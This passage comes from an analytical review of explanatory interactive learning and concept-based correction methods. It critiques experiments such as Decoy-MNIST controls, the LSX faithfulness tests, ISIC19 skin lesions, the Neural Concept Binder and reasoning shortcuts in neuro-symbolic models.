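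Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the relevant object in the network's description of the picture, for example from a cat to a dog, while keeping the question the same. The same network's accuracy fell to 16.3%, and it now gave few correct answers without using the picture properly. When they trained it on more accurate descriptions of the relevant objects, accuracy rose to 64.4%, so relying on the right objects clearly helps on a test that requires it. They didn't try HINT on this test, so it is still unknown whether human maps would beat random ones there.

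Friedrich and colleagues ran a similar control on Decoy-MNIST, using masks that marked a small rectangle away from both the digit and the square. With these arbitrary masks, RRR gained 3.3 points, counterexamples 0.3 and HINT 4.1, compared with 18 to 20 points with correct masks. The content of the feedback did matter here, even for HINT, although HINT's results with arbitrary masks varied widely between runs.

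CDEP, a method that Laura Rieger and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how much a marked region contributes to the output and penalises that contribution. It failed the control, gaining almost as much with arbitrary masks (17.8 points) as with correct ones (18.2). It gained only 3.5 points with empty masks, so penalising almost any region seems to help. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP's reliability is in doubt.

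Shrestha and colleagues' objection therefore applies to some methods and tests but not all. RRR and counterexamples pass the control on Decoy-MNIST, but that control is fairly easy. The rectangles sit at the top or bottom edge, where pictures of digits are nearly always blank, so the masks train the network to ignore pixels that contain almost no information. Inverted masks, like those Shrestha and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

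### Testing explanations by removing features

In the later LSX paper, Stammer and colleagues tested faithfulness directly by removing parts of the input and measuring how much the network's performance dropped. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the features that the explanation ranks as important, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop from removing those it ranks as unimportant, and should be low.

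| Data | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, LSX | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, LSX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −1.3 | 16.5 | 23.1 | −0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 14.0 | 18.8 | −4.2 | −8.6 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 59.3 | 63.3 | 21.7 | 7.7 |
| Birds | 64.5 | 64.6 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The ordinary network's explanations of digits misidentified the pixels it relied on. Removing the "important" pixels did not hurt its performance, while removing the "unimportant" ones lowered it by 23 points. These maps rely on gradients, which RRR also penalises, so the result supports the doubts about explainers. After LSX, the maps picked out pixels that the network did need. However, comprehensiveness rose by only about four points on CLEVR-Hans3, slightly more than the variation between runs, and by practically nothing on birds.

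This is better evidence than a wrong-reason score because it depends on what the network does when the input changes. But XIL requires more than faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of a confounded model would highlight the confounder. The digits, X-rays and birds in this test had no added confounders. The CLEVR-Hans3 scenes were confounded in both training and testing, so a network could score well on them while relying on the grey cube.

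Another reason for caution is that Stammer and colleagues compute each image map from the gradient for the picture's true class, so the map can reveal that class whatever the picture contains. After LSX, a simple linear model could identify the class from 99.9% of new digit maps, although the network itself classified only about 98% of the digits correctly. Some of the difference between the maps of different classes may therefore come from the label.

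LSX does badly when its explanations can't express the problem. On Color-MNIST, where the digit's own colour is the confounder, a map of important pixels can't show whether the network uses colour or shape. When Stammer and colleagues gave the critic images without the confounder, LSX reached 46.0%, while ordinary training with the same images reached 87.2%.

That 41-point gap overstates how much LSX hurt accuracy, because the ordinary network trained directly on the clean images, while the LSX learner received only the critic's feedback on them. Ordinary training without any clean images gave 59.3%, so about 28 of the points come from the missing images and the other 13 from LSX. A critic with clean data still made the model worse than having no critic. With only confounded images, LSX scored 57.6%, slightly below ordinary training. Stammer and colleagues expect that concept-based explanations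 would fix this, but leave the experiment to future work.

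## Narrow test data, learned concepts and large models

Most of XIL's successes come from data in which the experimenters planted a confounder. They knew what it was and could make test images without it. Outside CLEVR-Hans, it usually sat in one region of the image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Darmstadt lab, lists 29 data sets with known confounders. Of these, 26 are for classification, and most consist of images.

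The survey calls a confounder "perfect" if it appears in every example of one class and in no other class. Decoy-MNIST has confounders of this kind. Methods that learn from exceptions, such as a waterbird photographed on land, fail on perfect confounders because there are no exceptions. XIL handles them easily because a person can see the confounder in any picture and mark it. This is an advantage of XIL, but it also means the standard tests suit the method.

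High accuracy on clean test pictures shows only that a model avoids the confounder the testers knew about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that removing one shortcut can lead a model to rely on another.

Friedrich and colleagues also used the clean test pictures to choose λ, the weight of the explanation error. They tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the best test accuracy, which for HINT was 1,000 on digits and 0.1 on clothing. Someone without a clean test set couldn't choose λ this way, so the published scores are probably better than a first attempt on real data would be.

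Confounders can also change over time. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024), which Stammer co-authored, introduces a set of CLEVR scenes called ConCon to study this. The correct rule is always "a sphere and a small cube", but a network learns it in three successive tasks, each with its own confounder. Every positive picture also contains a blue object in the first task, a metal one in the second and a large one in the third.

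In one version of ConCon, each confounder appears only in its own task. The rule "blue or metal or large" then fits all the training data without referring to spheres or cubes, so remembering every task perfectly doesn't help a network avoid the shortcut. In a stricter version, blue objects can appear in the negative pictures of the other tasks, so a network that sees all three tasks together can learn that the shortcut fails. Busch and colleagues found that training on all the tasks at once could succeed where training on them in sequence failed, even when the network kept all the earlier pictures. They didn't test human correction, but the result matters for XIL because a person who corrects the first confounder may have to start again when the data change.

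### Skin lesions and diseased plants

ISIC19, a collection of about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, is a more realistic test. Its known confounder is a coloured patch next to some benign lesions. Nobody added the patches for the experiment, and the photographs may contain other confounders.

None of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues tried raised accuracy on the main test set above the uncorrected model's 88.4%. They had removed all pictures with patches from this set. For a supplementary test, they replaced the benign pictures with benign ones that had patches and kept the same malignant pictures.

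| Network | Test without patches | Test with patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 93.0% | 4.6 |
| RRR | 88.1% | 94.2% | 6.1 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 88.4% | 92.3% | 3.9 |
| RBR | 80.3% | 94.5% | 14.2 |
| CDEP | 87.9% | 92.3% | 4.4 |
| HINT | 87.7% | 92.8% | 5.1 |
| Counterexamples | 87.5% | 92.6% | 5.1 |

(RBR, "right for better reasons", is a variant of RRR that Stammer helped develop. Its penalty also takes into account how much a change to a training picture would change the model.)

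The corrections may have worked even though accuracy on the main test set stayed flat. That test set has no patches, whereas Decoy-MNIST's test pictures contain misleading squares. Many benign lesions in the training data have no patch either, so the network had to learn to recognise those in some other way, and a successful correction might not improve its answers on them.

The differences in the last column are more worrying. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the higher scores on pictures with patches as a sign that the networks still partly use the patches. If so, a successful correction should shrink the difference, but it grew with four of the six methods. The Grad-CAM version of RRR reduced it by only 0.7 points, although its attribution maps had almost stopped highlighting the patches.

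The pictures with patches may also be easier to classify for an unrelated reason, such as coming from a different clinic. A better test would be to paste a patch onto pictures of malignant lesions and count how many the network then classifies as benign, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the horse tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

Friedrich and colleagues are too generous to XIL when they argue that improved explanations show it is useful even where accuracy doesn't rise, because explanations and behaviour were only loosely connected in their other experiments. Correction did help them notice a second confounder, the dark corners. They left ISIC19 out of their remaining experiments because of such possible confounders, so their results on half masks and small numbers of masks come only from digits and clothing.

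The main scientific use of XIL is the plant study by Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, published in the same 2020 paper as the corrected horse classifier. The task was to tell healthy plants from diseased ones using ordinary photographs and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each point. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the background as a perfect confounder.

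This confounder came from the way the images were made, so the study is closer to real scientific work than tests that use grey squares. But the data set has only about 2,400 images, and a background is easy to mask. Showing that a correction worked would also require test images with different backgrounds, as in Heo and colleagues' experiment on leaves.

### Learning concepts without labels

Stammer's 2021 neuro-symbolic model avoids masks by letting people correct named concepts, but it has to be taught those concepts first. Its perception module was trained on labelled computer-drawn scenes like those in the test. Such labels would be expensive for photographs. They also limit what people can correct, because people can't write a rule about a confounder that isn't among the labelled concepts.

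Stammer's answer is the *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), or NCB, which learns concepts from unlabelled pictures. It starts with an existing network, SysBinder, which learns without labels by encoding pictures and reconstructing them. SysBinder assigns each object to a slot and divides each slot into blocks. Ideally, one block holds the object's colour and another its shape. This stage is called soft binding because the blocks contain continuous numbers, 2,048 per object in total.

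The next stage, hard binding, turns these numbers into discrete concepts. For each block, a clustering algorithm groups similar codes from many objects, and each group becomes a concept. NCB stores the average code of each group along with some typical examples. It then classifies a new object by looking up the nearest stored code:

concept for a block = concept of the stored code closest to the block's code

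Suppose a colour block holds just one number, and NCB has stored 2.0 as concept 9, 2.6 as concept 10 and 7.0 as concept 3. An object with the code 2.4 gets concept 10. If a person sees from the examples that concepts 9 and 10 are both purple, they can merge them by relabelling the entry at 2.6 as concept 9. The object then gets concept 9, although the network's weights haven't changed. A person can also delete a bad concept, or add a new one by storing codes from a few example pictures.

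These edits directly change what the next module receives, rather than working through the model's explanations as XIL's losses do. But they can't repair the soft binding. If a block mixes up size and colour, fixing it requires retraining SysBinder, and the methods the paper suggests for this include labels and XIL itself.

The discrete concepts keep most of the useful information. In one test, a decision tree learned to name the properties of CLEVR objects from either NCB's concepts or SysBinder's continuous codes. With 20 training examples, the concepts gave 88.6% accuracy and the continuous codes 79.1%. With 200 examples, the continuous codes were slightly ahead, at 97.6% against 96.8%. Part of NCB's advantage with 20 examples may come from the classifier, since a decision tree splits on one feature at a time and has trouble choosing among 2,048 of them with so little data.

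A harder test uses Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The solver gets up to ten example pictures per digit and must then identify all 51 pictures in the grid, since a single mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. If mistakes were independent, solving half of the puzzles would require about 98.7% accuracy on each picture.

With ten examples per digit, NCB solved about 50% of the puzzles, compared with 61% for a perception module trained on labels. These figures average very different results on CLEVR-Easy, where only colour and shape vary, and full CLEVR, where size and material vary too. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on each.

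| Source of concepts | Easy, 1 example | Easy, 10 examples | Full, 1 example | Full, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 35.2% | 44.4% | 54.9% | 77.7% |
| NCB | 6.1% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| NCB edited by GPT-4 | 34.6% | 61.8% | 1.1% | 27.8% |
| NCB edited by simulated human | 54.4% | 70.1% | 3.2% | 49.0% |

With ten examples, NCB beat the labelled module on the easy scenes but solved only half as many puzzles on the full ones. Its results also varied widely between training runs. On full CLEVR, *Neural Concept Binder* gives a second average for the simulated human's edits, 72.7%, which leaves out models with poor soft binding. The two averages and their standard deviations imply that one of the three models was left out and that it solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles even after the edits.

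GPT-4's edits helped when there were few examples. They hurt when there were many, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and so removed or merged useful concepts. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The "human" edits came from a program that trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true properties and deleted the concepts that were unimportant to the tree's predictions. A real person would have to judge many concepts from example pictures. NCB uses 16 blocks for full CLEVR, most with up to 50 concepts, although the objects vary in only 15 named properties (three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials).

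The most direct comparison with XIL uses a simplified CLEVR-Hans3, in which a single object determines each class. A classifier trained on NCB's concepts scored 99.2% on confounded validation pictures but 79.3% on clean test pictures, so it relied on the colour grey. Correcting it with the XIL loss helped, but setting the grey concepts to zero and retraining the classifier worked better. Zeroing the concepts is also simpler because it adds no second loss to balance against the first.

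That comparison used one trained model. Switching off grey completely without affecting other colours is also difficult. When people inspected the concepts behind one classifier's decisions, they found grey in four blocks, and the concept in one of them also covered red objects. Another concept covered blue, green and purple. Zeroing a mixed concept removes information about the other colours too, and missing one of the grey concepts lets the classifier keep using the confounder.

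All of these experiments use scenes derived from CLEVR. Even for such simple pictures, training SysBinder took about 108 hours of GPU time.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Mixed concepts are part of a wider problem for neuro-symbolic models. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning shortcuts, where a model gives the right labels although its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

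In their example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its "red light" concept responds to both and its "pedestrian" concept never responds. The car still stops every time it should, so its accuracy on this task is perfect. Suppose the rules then change to let the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If a pedestrian is on the road during an emergency, the "pedestrian" concept does not respond, so the car proceeds anyway.

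Accuracy on the original task can't reveal the error, because both meanings lead to the same decisions. Marconato and colleagues write that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to detect and prevent without concept labels, and that doing so with few labels is still an open problem.

This weakens the case for correcting concepts instead of pixels. A person who tells a model never to use grey is correcting whatever its "grey" entry responds to, which may not be grey. The 2021 model has some protection because its concepts came from labels. NCB lacks that protection but has a different one. It learns its concepts by reconstructing pictures rather than by predicting the final answer, and a code that confused pedestrians with red lights would make a poor reconstruction. But somebody still has to name NCB's concepts by looking at examples, and a few examples of a concept that covers both red and grey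 might all be red.

### Larger models

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so a useful correction method has to work on one that is already trained. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training a network on confounded pictures for 50 epochs (passes through the data) before correcting it. Four of the six methods recovered the lost accuracy, while CDEP and RBR did not. This is encouraging, but the network had only two convolutional layers.

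Some explainers also make training much slower. RBR needs second-order derivatives, which measure how gradients change, and this made training 10 to 13 times slower than usual. Friedrich and colleagues call RBR infeasible for larger image data sets. Training with methods based on Grad-CAM took about three times as long as usual, but Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks.

A model that handles both pictures and text answered 85.7% of test questions correctly after training with LSX, compared with 85.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both figures come from a single run, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody corrected the model during the LSX training.

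Stammer's more recent co-authored work applies concepts to larger models, but mostly makes those models easier to inspect. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) moves from computer-drawn scenes to photographs and doesn't require anyone to label concepts. An existing object detector finds the objects, a method based on the image-and-text model CLIP describes each one in words, and a simple linear classifier makes the decision from those words.

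On a new test where the class depends on a logical rule about the objects in a photograph, the method reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for a comparable model that describes only the whole picture. However, its detector had been trained on the photo collection used to build the test. With a general-purpose detector, accuracy was 62.4%. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* doesn't test human correction and acknowledges that the method doesn't solve shortcut learning, although it allows more detailed control of the concepts.

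*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to correction, in language models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. A person writes rules over these concepts, such as "terrorism implies unsafe". A logic program applies the rules while the model runs, and its conclusions can steer the model's output by strengthening or weakening the matching features.

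With this system, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 95.3% of the hardest questions in a test of logical deduction, up from 50.3%, which is about chance. Helff and colleagues gave the logic program the rules from each question, and the program did the deducing, which makes the improvement less surprising. In a test of detecting unsafe text, balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe text equally, rose from 57.9% with single features to 83.0% with the most flexible kind of concept. It was only 62.0% for misinformation, where the autoencoder seemed to lack suitable features.

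People can change these rules without retraining the model, much as they can edit NCB's stored concepts. But Helff and colleagues wrote rules for tasks they had defined in advance. They didn't start with a language model that had learned a confounder, show people its explanations and test whether their corrections removed it.
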